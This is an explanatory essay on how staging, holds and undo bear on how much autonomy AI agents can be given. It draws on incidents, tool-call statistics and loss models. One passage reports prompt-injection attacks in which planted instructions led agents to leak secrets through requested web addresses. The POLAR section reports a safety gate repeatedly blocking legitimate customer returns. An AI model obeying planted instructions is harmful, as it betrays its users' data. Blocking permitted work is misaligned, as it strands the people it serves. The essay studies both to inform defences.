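In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August its software turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). After about 45 minutes Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It ultimately lost over $460 million.

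The fault came from a software release. Knight had eight servers that sent orders to the market, and a technician forgot to copy the new program to one of them. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new program reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so seven servers handled orders with that setting correctly and the eighth ran the old code. Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades in 2005, so the old function no longer stopped when an order had been filled.

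After Knight Capital's trading malfunction, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* lists them with their price limits. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and briefly rose above $14. The exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at $4.68 or more, so sales to Knight at $4.67 stood, even though that price was a third above the previous close.

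The error covered more than 20 stocks, so only trades at least 30 per cent away from the reference price qualified for cancellation. Most of Knight's trades were far below that threshold. The SEC found that Knight had accounted for most of the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10 per cent, and many of the others moved less. Trades were cancelled in six of the 154 stocks, or about 4 per cent, though the share of its losses that Knight avoided may have been higher or lower.

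Knight asked the SEC for an exemption that would have let it cancel more of the trades, and the SEC refused. An Associated Press report in the Lincoln Daily News (2012) quotes Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, as saying, "This was an error, by any definition this was an error". Nobody disputed that, but Knight's counterparties had not made the error. CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's notice, reports that the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said clear rules on which trades the exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty.

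Knight therefore had to compensate for its purchases by selling the shares. Its own orders had pushed many prices up, and The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) reports that the losses appeared to come from selling the overvalued shares back at lower prices. Knight could offset each purchase with a sale, but nothing limited how much money it would lose on that sale.

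A limit on Knight's position could have prevented most of the loss. The account that collected the unwanted shares already had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The firm's positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would have stopped orders within about a second. If Knight had lost the same proportion on $2 million as it did on the full amount, it would have lost about $140,000, plus something more on orders already on their way to the exchanges.

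Knight's staff had a chance to notice the fault earlier. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

When the engineers finally responded, they made things worse by removing the new program from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old function on those servers too. An earlier version is safe to restore only if it still works under current conditions, and nobody at Knight had tested that.

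### Releasing software to a few machines first

In a staged rollout, a company sends new software to a small share of machines, waits, and continues only if they still work properly. Engineers call the first group a canary, after the birds that miners once carried to detect poisonous gas. A typical sequence has four steps:

1. The company installs the new version on, say, 1 per cent of machines.
2. Monitoring software compares crashes, errors and response times with those of the machines on the old version.
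3. If the new version does worse, the software automatically returns the first group to the old one.
4. If it does as well for a set time, the company moves on to 10 per cent, then 50 per cent, then everyone.

Releasing software in stages is useful only if the machines in each stage do the work that might go wrong. Knight installed its new program on a few servers at a time over several days, but the customer orders that used it began only on 1 August, so the earlier stages could not show how the servers would handle them.

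The first group also has to be large enough to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one computer in 1,000, a group of 100 has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing an affected machine, while a group of 5,000 has a chance of more than 99 per cent. The group has to resemble the rest too, because a fault that affects only Windows computers will not appear in a test on Macs.

### Seventy-eight minutes at CrowdStrike

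CrowdStrike makes software that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released an update that crashed Windows computers, and it withdrew the update at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). More than eight million devices crashed in those 78 minutes, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

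CrowdStrike's update required its security software to check a 21st item of data, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read past the end of the list, it crashed Windows. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch, and four earlier updates of the same type had worked, because they all accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to read it.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had been switched off or offline during the 78 minutes, but it did little for many of the others. The security software starts early when Windows boots, so an affected computer could crash again before it downloaded the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave a workaround for machines that could not stay online. Someone had to start each computer in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file, often in person. If the disk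 was encrypted, they might also need a recovery key.

The repair took days. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that on 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of connected Windows machines was about 99 per cent of the number before the incident. That number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so recovery was close to complete, but passengers had still missed their flights.

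CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. These protections did not cover the smaller updates that describe new kinds of attack, which CrowdStrike sent out quickly to protect customers. A company that had chosen an older version of the main program could therefore still receive the faulty update.

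After the incident, CrowdStrike began releasing these updates in stages too, waiting before each wider group, and let customers choose when and where to install them. If it had first sent the July update to 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, and stopped there, about 80,000 computers would have failed instead of eight million. Those 80,000 would still have needed repair, because a computer that cannot stay running cannot automatically return to the old version.

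If attackers are already using a new method, delaying the update that protects against it by a day leaves customers exposed for another day. An hour's delay might be a reasonable compromise to catch a fault that makes computers crash at once, but it would be too short to catch one that slowly corrupts files, which users might not report for a week.

### Stopping a dose and undoing it

A nurse can stop an infusion pump in a second, but the drug already delivered stays in the patient. If the pump delivers 60 millilitres an hour and the nurse stops it after 15 minutes, the patient has received 15 millilitres. Stopping a physical action prevents further effects but does not remove those that have already occurred, as undoing it would.

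Suppose a hospital's agent enters an order at 14:00 for 10 milligrams of morphine, due at 20:00, but the doctor wanted 1 milligram. The staff can cancel the order during those six hours without affecting the patient. A pharmacist may notice that the dose is too high for the patient's age and weight. The nurse may later scan the patient's wristband and the drug's label, which can reveal the wrong patient or the wrong drug but not this mistake, because the syringe matches the order. If the doctor cancels at 19:58, the nurse may already have left for the bedside and may not hear about it in time.

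Once the patient has the morphine, the staff can compensate by giving naloxone, a drug that blocks its effects. Naloxone can wear off before the morphine does, so the staff have to keep watching the patient's breathing and may need to give another dose of naloxone. Naloxone also takes away the pain relief she needed. Many other drugs have no antidote, and the staff can only support the patient while her body clears the drug.

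A hospital can't safely hold every drug order for longer. A patient with a severe infection may need antibiotics within an hour, and waiting for approval could harm her more than a small error in the dose. The hospital could instead let routine doses through and require a second person to check unusually large doses or especially dangerous drugs.

### Robots that rehearse and move slowly

Suppose a laboratory robot must add a chemical to 40 plates, each holding 96 blood samples. If its instructions name the wrong chemical, nobody can take it out. The laboratory can work up to the full run in steps, much like a staged rollout. It first simulates the movements to look for collisions, then runs the robot with water, then processes one real plate and has a technician check the result. A mistake at that point ruins 96 samples instead of 3,840. The laboratory can also keep part of each sample in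 a freezer as a backup, as long as the robot has no access to the freezer.

A simulation tests the instructions against a model of the bench. If a technician has moved a rack since the model's last update, the simulated arm passes safely through a space where the real arm will hit glass. Cameras or sensors can check that the bench still matches the model just before the run starts.

Speed limits give people more time to stop a robot. Suppose a person needs half a second to press the stop button and the robot then slows at 5 metres per second squared. An arm moving at 2 metres a second travels 1 metre before it starts to brake and another 40 centimetres before it stops. International safety standards set a limit of 25 centimetres a second when a person guides an industrial robot by hand at close range. At that speed, the arm travels about 13 centimetres in all. Factories would produce much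 less if they used this limit all day, so they usually keep people behind a fence while the robot works at full speed.

Stopping a machine can itself cause damage. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is carrying, and a drone that switches off its motors in flight falls. Many machines therefore brake under control before cutting the power, and a drone can hover or land. Before a machine starts work, its designers have to choose a safe way for it to stop.

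### Mistakes that fit under the limit

A limit doesn't prevent mistakes smaller than the limit, and these can add up. Suppose an investor lets an agent spend up to $10,000 a day on shares, and the agent buys $9,000 of the wrong company's shares every day. After 21 trading days it has bought $189,000 of them without breaking the rule. A rollout that moves on to the next group every hour, without a check on the previous one, has the same weakness.

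The investor could make each day's allowance depend on a check of the previous day's purchases. Software could compare the companies she asked for with those on the broker's confirmations and pause the agent if they differed. This would limit the wrong purchases to $9,000.

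## What share of consequential actions can be staged or undone?

Estimates of how often agents do something irreversible range from less than 1 per cent to more than half, mainly because researchers have counted different things. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts individual tool calls and estimates that 0.8 per cent are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi counted tools instead of calls, and labelled 57 per cent of the tools that change anything as irreversible. Counting whole tasks gives different figures, and none of these counts shows how many actions could have been delayed for a check.

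### Counting calls

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. A Claude model classified each call separately and judged 0.8 per cent of them, such as sending an email to a customer, to be irreversible.

The percentage is low partly because many calls only read something. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), for example, a test in which coding agents program the rules of games, six models used 35 to 54 per cent of their calls to inspect files and other material, and 15 to 43 per cent to modify something. If a quarter of the calls in Anthropic's sample changed something, 3.2 per cent of those changes were irreversible. Many changes are also edits to an agent's own working files, which nobody would pay to reverse. If only one call in 20 was a consequential action, and those included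 all the irreversible ones, 16 per cent of consequential actions were irreversible.

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Coding agents usually work on files with a saved history, so their calls may lower the overall share that is irreversible. But even if no software call was irreversible, only about 1.6 per cent of the remaining calls would be. A single field could still have a much higher share without changing the total much. If customer service made up 2 per cent of the calls and a fifth of its calls were irreversible, it would add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall share.

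Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that work in many small steps. A coding agent that edits a file 300 times has 300 chances of appearing in the sample, while a purchasing agent that signs one contract after ten searches has 11.

Anthropic acknowledges several other limits. The sample covers one company's models, and Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of the "irreversible" calls may have been tests that affected nobody. Its researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules. Classifier errors could also change the estimate substantially because the classifier flagged only 0.8 per cent of all calls. Even if every flag was wrong, the false positives would amount to no more than that 0.8 per cent, but the classifier could have missed many more irreversible calls than it found.

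Some of those errors would be hard to avoid, because it's often impossible to tell from a call whether anyone can undo it. Requests like the one that deleted PocketOS's database were permanent until a week later, when Railway extended its 48-hour window for undoing deletions to cover them. A classifier given only the request and the preceding conversation could not have told whether the deletion was permanent.

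### Counting tools

Waghmare and Sufi's registry lists 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Under their draft labels, 333 tools (62.1 per cent) change nothing. Of the other 203, 49 (24.1 per cent) are restorable or compensable, 39 are hard to recover from, and 115 (56.7 per cent) are irreversible.

A much larger survey, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), found a similar share of tools that change nothing. It used a language model to classify 177,436 public MCP tools, and 64 per cent of them only read data or help an agent reason. However, tools that act on the outside world account for 65 per cent of downloads, up from 27 per cent 16 months earlier. Download counts don't show how often agents call a tool or for what. For example, an agent may use a browser tool to click on a hundred pages without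 buying anything.

The registry's labels are uncertain, since Sufi's AI-assisted review agreed with only 75 of the 148 draft labels it checked and rated 67 tools as harder to undo. It disagreed most about the 31 tools that the draft labeled "restorable". It confirmed only 1 of those labels and changed 15 to "compensable", 10 to "hard to recover" and 5 to "irreversible". But it confirmed 30 of the 34 "irreversible" labels it checked.

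The sample included a larger share of some classes than others, so the 148 ratings do not directly describe the registry. Applying the review's results for each class to all the tools in that class gives a rough correction, which raises the irreversible share of tools that change something from 57 to about 65 per cent. The combined share of restorable and compensable tools stays at about 23 per cent, but nearly all of these tools are compensable in the corrected estimate. Any errors in the review carry over into the corrected figures.

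The labels also lean towards the worst case, because the registry starts from the broadest effect a tool can have. A tool that sends changes to a database counts as irreversible, even though most of its calls might be easy to undo, such as spelling corrections. Narrower rules lower the class for some harmless uses, but only where the registry includes such rules.

A tool that changes nothing can still do harm by disclosing information. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent, and could link each of 29 successful attacks to a particular action. A rule that stopped the agent before every change would have caught 18 of them. The registry normally counts fetching a web page as changing nothing, so catching the other 11 required treating a web visit as a possible leak, since an agent can reveal a secret by including it in the address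 it requests.

### Why both figures can be right

If agents called all 536 tools equally often, 21.5 per cent of their calls would be irreversible, about 27 times Anthropic's figure. In practice, agents make most of their calls to a few tools. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, found that the three most used tools accounted for over 80 per cent of Claude's calls and 95 per cent of those made by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

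Suppose an office agent has ten tools. Five read or edit private files, and the other five send emails, publish posts, make payments, place orders and delete accounts. If the agent makes 1,000 calls and 992 of them read or edit files, only 0.8 per cent of its calls are irreversible, even though half of its tools are.

A count of tools is useful for deciding which ones to give an agent, because what a tool can do matters even if the agent seldom uses it. A count of calls is useful for estimating how many approvals a reviewer would have to handle. Neither count works well for a command line, which an agent can use to list a folder or erase a disk. In *GameLogicBench*, the six models made between 30 and 51 per cent of their calls through a command line.

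### From calls to tasks

A principal usually hands over a whole task, so a low rate of irreversible actions per call can understate the risk. If each call has the same chance *p* of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance that a task of *n* calls contains at least one irreversible action is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.8 per cent, that chance is 33 per cent for a task of 50 calls, 55 per cent for 100 calls and 80 per cent for 200.

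Tasks of this length are common in tests of coding agents. The six models in *GameLogicBench* averaged 34 to 57 calls per session. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), where agents make long upgrades to existing programs, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 100 calls per task and GPT-5.4 averaged 163.

The calls are not independent, though. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers almost 2 million calls by coding agents working for real users. The agents often began by reading and searching, and their last calls before reporting back were most often Git or GitHub commands that saved or uploaded the results. Actions with outside effects therefore tend to cluster at the end of a task, and their number varies by kind of task, from none to many.

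Irreversible calls affect a smaller share of tasks when they are clustered. If 0.8 per cent of calls are irreversible, 1,000 tasks of 200 calls each include 1,600 irreversible calls. If these are scattered at random, about 800 tasks contain at least one. If they all come from 100 customer mailings that each send 16 emails, only 100 tasks do, or 10 per cent. But a company that used its agent only for such mailings would find irreversible calls in every task.

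When consequential actions are spread evenly across runs, more of the runs contain at least one. Most of the ordinary runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed came from simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, where the agent typically has to change a booking or an order. The runs averaged only seven calls. Yet of the 770 that had originally succeeded, 651, or 85 per cent, contained at least one call that the software classed as compensable or worse. That rate is not comparable with Anthropic's, because the category is broader than Anthropic's "irreversible" and the tasks were designed to need such changes. But it does show that short tasks can be harder to undo completely than long ones.

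### A ratio for each task

In April 2026, Zhai and colleagues proposed a way to rate a task before it starts. Their reversibility ratio is the share of the agent's available tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible. For example, a travel-booking agent with four tools for searching and drafting, and four for booking flights, booking hotels, sending emails and paying, has a ratio of 4/8, or 0.5.

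They infer that, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × *n* of the actions in a task of *n* actions will be costly or impossible to undo. For the travel agent, that would be at least 50 of 100 actions. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, but a real agent might search 90 times, make three bookings and send two emails. The ratio also doesn't distinguish between a hotel booking with free cancellation and a non-refundable payment.

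The researchers tested the ratio on three simulated tasks: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. They changed the available tools to produce ratios of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and had the user revise the instructions partway through. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The researchers compared their agent with one that knew the final instructions from the start, so the difference in scores measures how much the late change lowered their agent's score.

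That difference was 0.19 points at a ratio of 1, where every tool was harmless or reversible. In the paper's score table, it was 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75, 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25, though the paper's text gives 0.87 for the lowest ratio. The test supports the idea that late changes do more harm once an agent has some tools it can't simply reverse, but not the use of the ratio as a finer scale, because the difference shrank as the ratio dropped from 0.75 to 0.25.

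### How many actions could wait?

All these counts measure whether an action can be undone, not whether a principal can hold it first. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software that treats the two properties separately. When an agent books a holiday, the software lets it reserve the hotel at once, because the agent needs the confirmation and can cancel later. Like the outbox that Chen and colleagues designed, the software holds the email to the customer, in this case until every booking has succeeded. The agent sees only that the message is queued.

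Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 cases in which an email should not have gone out, for instance because an earlier step had failed. Their software held back all 500, while a system that relied on compensating steps afterwards let 400 out. The software also released all 500 emails in a separate set that should have gone out. But when the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, the software let through 300 of the 500 unwanted emails. It also does not check whether an email's content is correct, so a person or another program would still have to do that.

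No published study appears to count how many of agents' actions could be held this way. The table compares the main cases on the five questions that determine how far a principal can rely on undoing an action.

| Action | Can the principal hold it first? | Reversal window | Who may use it | Accepted grounds | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US batch payment (ACH) | Yes | Five banking days after settlement | The sender | Duplicate, wrong payee or amount, a few others | No figure; fails if the account is empty |
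| US wire | Yes | Freely until the sender's bank acts; then only with consent | The sender, if the banks agree | After the payee's bank accepts: duplicate, wrong payee, overpayment or no authority | Banks froze 58% of the money in FBI fraud cases, which include other transfers |
| US instant payment | Yes | None | The sender can only ask | The payee's bank can refuse | No figure |
| Pix payment in Brazil | Yes | 80 days | The sender, through a bank | Fraud; a bank's own failure | 9.3% of contested value in 2025, under the old rules |
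| Cryptocurrency transfer | Yes, with a second key | None once it is on the ledger | Nobody, though some companies can freeze funds | Crime or a legal order, for a freeze | Rarely |
| Card purchase | Yes, before checkout | Often 120 days | The buyer, through the card issuer | Fraud, non-delivery, duplicate charge | No figure; unlikely for an agent's poor choice |
| Email | Yes | None from Gmail after 30 seconds; 365 days by default between Outlook colleagues | The sender | Any | Over 90% among Microsoft's staff, including emails already read |
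| Chat message | Yes, as a draft | Two minutes on iMessage; 60 hours on WhatsApp | The sender | Any | No figure; people may have read it |
| Edit to a private file | Yes | As long as the old version exists | The principal | Any | Reliably, unless others have edited the same lines |
| Database change | Yes, until commit | As long as the old values exist | The principal | Any | Exactly before commit; less surely afterwards |
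| Deletion of cloud data | Yes | Often 7 to 90 days; sometimes none | The account holder | Any | No figure; fails if the copies go too |
| EU consumer's online purchase | Yes | 14 days, from delivery for goods | The buyer | Any, but not for most travel | It is a legal right, so normally |
| Contract between companies | Yes | None, unless the contract gives one | Whoever the contract names, or a court | The contract's terms; a few kinds of mistake | Rarely without a clause |
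| US share trade | Yes, but the price may move | Usually 30 minutes to complain | A broker | A price far from the market's | Exchange cancelled trades in 6 of Knight's 154 stocks |
| Software release | Yes, in stages | While the old version still works | The publisher | Any | CrowdStrike's customers needed about ten days to recover |
| Drug dose or robot movement | Yes, except in an emergency | None; staff can stop it or offset some effects | Staff on the spot | Any | Depends on the drug or material |
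| Notice of appeal | Yes, until the deadline | A party can usually abandon it later | The party that filed it | Any | Usually; a missed deadline is much harder to repair |

The principal can hold every action in the table for at least a short time. Once the actions have taken effect, the principal can reverse only about half of them without anyone else's agreement, and several of those only within a short window or for a few accepted reasons.

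The following is a rough estimate for ordinary office work, based on these cases and not on any measurement. Suppose an agent takes 100 consequential actions in a week: 50 emails to outsiders, 20 supplier payments, 15 orders and bookings, and 15 changes to shared records. Nearly all of them could wait a minute, and perhaps 80 to 90 could wait an hour without serious harm, since most invoices and emails are not that urgent. The company could count on undoing only the 15 record changes on its own, and later edits might make even those hard to reverse.

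The main exceptions are court filings close to a deadline, replies in a live conversation, orders at a price that may change, and emergencies. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the agent's job. An agent that prepares next week's payroll could delay almost all of its actions overnight, but one that answers customers in a live chat could rarely wait even an hour.

Other actions can be delayed only if someone checks them again before release. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that plans to put a copy of some data into use after reading that the copy has passed its checks. During the delay, a routine audit may update the copy's version number, which is harmless, or the copy may fail a new check, which makes the plan unsafe. A system that cancels the action after any change would stop it needlessly in the first case, while a system that ignores changes would release bad data in the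 second.

### Why nobody has weighted actions by harm

Every count so far gives trivial and ruinous actions equal weight. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 992 are reversible and put £1 each at risk. Of the eight irreversible calls, seven are emails that put £10 each at risk and one is a £50,000 payment to a stranger. The irreversible calls make up only 0.8 per cent of the total but account for 98 per cent of the money at risk. If all eight were meeting reminders instead, and one of the reversible calls deleted a £50,000 database that had a good backup, the irreversible calls would account for almost none of the money at risk.

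No published study appears to have made this calculation with real data. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, while retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, although retrieving a record changes nothing. Anthropic treats the ratings as useful mainly for comparing actions. A 4 does not mean twice the harm of a 2, so the ratings can't be added up to get total harm. Averages also hide the rare call that goes badly wrong, and Anthropic left out groups with too few calls or customers.

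Stein comes closer to measuring the stakes by linking each tool to an occupation. In an American government survey, workers report how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances, and their answers are used to score each occupation from 0 to 100. Stein counts tools for occupations above 75 as high-stakes. Most tools that act on the world fall between 50 and 75, but tools for financial transactions are a fast-growing exception. Because the score describes the occupation rather than the action, a tool that reads a bank balance and one that empties the account could receive the same score if both support the same occupation.

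To weight actions properly, we would need to know how likely each one is to be wrong, how large the loss would be if it were, and how much of that loss would remain after any recovery. Different parties usually hold these facts. The company that supplies the AI model sees the tool call but rarely learns what happened next. A bank sees only the payment. The agent's principal may know the loss months later but have no record of the tool call that caused it.

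## How much autonomy do staging and undo make safe?

A company can reasonably let an agent act alone when the expected loss from its mistakes is smaller than the cost of checking its work. Staging and undo lower that loss, but only for mistakes that somebody notices in time. The same agent might therefore edit documents without approval but need it for each payment to a new supplier.

### A simple model

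The expected loss per action is:

*p* × [(1 − *r*)*L* + *rC*]

Here *p* is the chance that the action is a mistake, *L* is the full loss if nobody corrects it, and *C* is the cost of reversing it. The chance of a successful reversal, *r*, is the chance that somebody notices the mistake in time multiplied by the chance that the reversal then works.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of an agent's payments are mistakes, each mistake costs $5,000 if it stands, a reversal costs $50 in staff time, and staff notice 80 per cent of mistakes in time. Suppose also that reversals work 9.3 per cent of the time, a figure borrowed from the recovery rate of Brazil's old Pix return mechanism. Then *r*, the share of mistakes that are noticed in time and reversed, is 0.8 × 0.093, or about 0.074. The expected loss is 0.01 × (0.926 × $5,000 + 0.074 × $50), or about $46 per payment.

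Now suppose the company holds every payment and can always cancel it during the hold. If staff still notice 80 per cent of mistakes in time, *r* rises to 0.8 and the expected loss falls to about $10. The hold saves about $36 per payment, so it is worthwhile if the delay and any extra checking cost less than that.

| Assumptions | Loss without a hold | Loss with a hold | Saving per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
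| As above | $46 | $10 | $36 |
| Staff notice 95% of mistakes instead of 80% | $46 | $3 | $43 |
| The hold is short, and staff notice only 30% of mistakes during it | $46 | $35 | $11 |
| The payees are known suppliers, and 90% of reversals work | $14 | $10 | $4 |
| The agent makes a tenth as many mistakes | $5 | $1 | $4 |

Better checking hardly helps without a hold on payments, because staff who notice a mistake usually can't get the money back. With a hold, the same improvement cuts the remaining loss by more than two-thirds. A hold helps much less with payments to known suppliers, so a company could hold only payments to new payees and send the rest immediately.

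An action with a low expected cost can still carry the risk of a ruinous loss. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5 million has an expected cost of $5,000, but a company with $100,000 in the bank can't treat that risk as a routine expense. The full loss also includes harm to other people. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that coworkers, clients and passengers may bear the effects of an action without having seen the request behind it.

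The formula also treats each action separately, although mistakes can be connected. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models errors that make further errors more likely because the agent uses its own faulty output in the next step. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible step can limit which corrections are possible later. If an agent buys a non-refundable flight to the wrong city and then books a hotel and a meeting room there, the flight's *L* should include some of the later costs.

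The value of *p* also differs between actions when somebody is attacking the agent, because a thief who can steer it will choose an irreversible payment over a reversible edit.

### When is it worth asking a person?

Asking a person also has drawbacks, including the chance that the person is wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models a robot that has failed at a task and can either attempt the repair that matches its own diagnosis or first ask a human, whose answer is correct 80 per cent of the time. The robot should ask if its diagnoses are right 40 per cent of the time, because acting then has an expected loss of 7.0 units, compared with 5.4 for asking. If its diagnoses are right 80 per cent of the time, it should act, since the expected loss is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. The two choices have the same expected loss when the robot is right about 59 per cent of the time.

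*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar calculation to an agent's tool calls. Its software multiplies the chance of an error by the harm it would do, then picks the suitable response that uses the fewest resources. It can run the call, check it automatically, try it in an isolated copy of the system or ask a person. Reversibility limits the choice, so the software can try a reversible change in a copy but sends the most consequential irreversible actions to a person.

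In a simulation of 20 rounds of 6,000 runs, with 20 actions per run, a run counted as harmful if at least one serious action went wrong. With no checks, about 33 per cent of runs were harmful. A rule that concentrated checks on the actions most likely to be wrong reduced this to 14.75 per cent. The software being tested reduced it to 7.02 per cent with the same amount of computing, but the rate rose to 15.53 per cent when the part that uses reversibility was removed.

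That rise partly follows from the simulation's assumptions. The researchers assumed that the automatic check would remove 58 per cent of errors, a trial in a copy 85 per cent and a person's approval 96 per cent. Without reversibility, the software could use only the automatic check. The result therefore supports matching the check to the action, but a real company would gain less if its reviewers missed more errors than the researchers assumed.

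A simpler rule ranked actions by the chance of an error times the harm. It did slightly better, with 5.82 per cent of runs harmful, but it sent 12.6 per cent of actions to a person, compared with 8.7 per cent for the researchers' software.

### Permissions by class

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a permission for each of their five classes. The last column applies them to an example office agent that takes 100 consequential actions in a week, assuming its payments are hard to recover and earlier versions of the records it changes are saved.

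| Class | Suggested permission | Actions in the example week |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Act without asking | None, since reading is not a consequential action |
| R1, restorable | Act, then notify the principal | 15 changes to shared records |
| R2, compensable | Ask, or act within a budget approved in advance | 15 orders and bookings |
| R3, hard to recover | Ask before each action | 20 supplier payments |
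| R4, irreversible | Never act without explicit authorisation | 50 emails to outsiders |

Without a budget for the bookings, a person would have to approve 85 of the 100 actions. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 43 minutes a week.

More than half of that time would go on emails, many of them trivial. If 1 per cent of routine emails contain a mistake that costs $10, the expected loss is 10 cents per email. A 30-second review by somebody who earns $40 an hour costs about 33 cents, which is more than it would save even if the reviewer caught every mistake. The same review would be worthwhile for a payment with an expected loss of $46.

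The company could therefore let the agent act without approval where little is at stake. Suppose the agent can send emails that have no attachment and go to people the company already writes to, which covers 40 of the 50 emails, and can make bookings within a budget for cancellation fees. Only 30 actions would then need approval, which would take 15 minutes a week. Some bad emails would get through, but the reviewer would have more time for the payments.

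People seem to want a similar division. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that students using a general-purpose agent gave it wide latitude for low-stakes work but wanted to confirm irreversible actions that other people would see.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* considers three factors when deciding how closely software should monitor an agent:

- Stakes are the seriousness of a failure. Access to financial data is high-stakes, while scheduling a meeting is low-stakes.
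- Reversibility is how easily somebody can correct a failure.
- Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that chooses and combines its own tools needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed sequence.

In the model above, stakes correspond to *L*, and reversibility to *r* and *C*. Affordances affect *p*, because an agent with more freedom has more ways to go wrong. The framework gives no numbers, and its examples are broad. For instance, it lists financial transactions as irreversible, although an American company can reverse a duplicate batch payment within five banking days.

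*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important factor because it "converts an error into a cost", but it also considers whether a person has time to decide. If a price expires in one minute and a competent reviewer needs three, the company can't require approval for each purchase. It has to let the agent buy within limits or not use the agent for this job.

Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, already bases some permissions on whether an action can be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that replaces most requests for approval with automatic checks. The agent can edit files inside the user's project without approval or an automatic check, because the user can review those edits in the version history. A second AI model checks riskier actions, such as commands and changes outside the project.

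### A gate that looks for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that blocks an action if it can't find a good enough way to undo it. A person first writes down which tools can reverse which others, and what each reversal leaves unrepaired. Before an airline agent changes a flight, for example, the software searches this list for tool calls that would restore the booking under current conditions.

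Each step in that recovery plan gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores up to 1, compensation scores less because of fees or other losses, and an irreversible step scores 0. The plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a plan with steps scoring 0.99, 0.86 and 0.81 scores 0.81 and just passes the threshold of 0.80.

The researchers tested six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Each model attempted 50 tasks in each field, three times per task. The gate raised the average task score, which also runs from 0 to 1, in eight of the 18 combinations of model and field.

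On airline tasks, the gate helped weaker models most. Four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points, including Qwen3-8B, which rose from 0.35 to 0.46. The two strongest got worse, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from 0.66 to 0.54. On shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The gate blocked that model 253 times from returning or exchanging delivered items, even though customers often have good reason to request this.

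Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the researchers removed the reversals that applied to the airline's tools, so the gate blocked nearly every change. The score rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 with the full gate. Blocking a weak agent's changes to bookings may have been enough to raise the score. The score also doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented, only whether the agent completed the task as the test required.

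A customer may want an action that can't be undone, so asking for confirmation makes more sense than refusing. The researchers built a version that does this, but they have no reliable figures on how well it works.

Refusing in the middle of a task can also cause a loss. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent that pays a deposit to reserve a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the tenant's complete bank history and biometric identification, and security software correctly stops the process. The tenant loses the deposit without a chance to negotiate. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the software should show the tenant both possible losses before it stops, and let them choose.

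### What a tool's own labels reveal

An agent's software can't apply any of these rules without information about what each tool does. Under the Model Context Protocol, a developer can label a tool as read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems. According to the protocol's documentation, users should not trust these labels unless they trust the source.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the developer's labels into their five classes and compared the results with their own draft ratings. The two disagreed for 118 of the 481 tools for which they could do this, or about a quarter. The labels put 85 tools in a harder-to-undo class than the draft ratings did, and 33 in an easier one. For 20 tools, the labels would have let the agent act without approval where the draft ratings required it. Ten of the tools labelled read-only were in the irreversible class.

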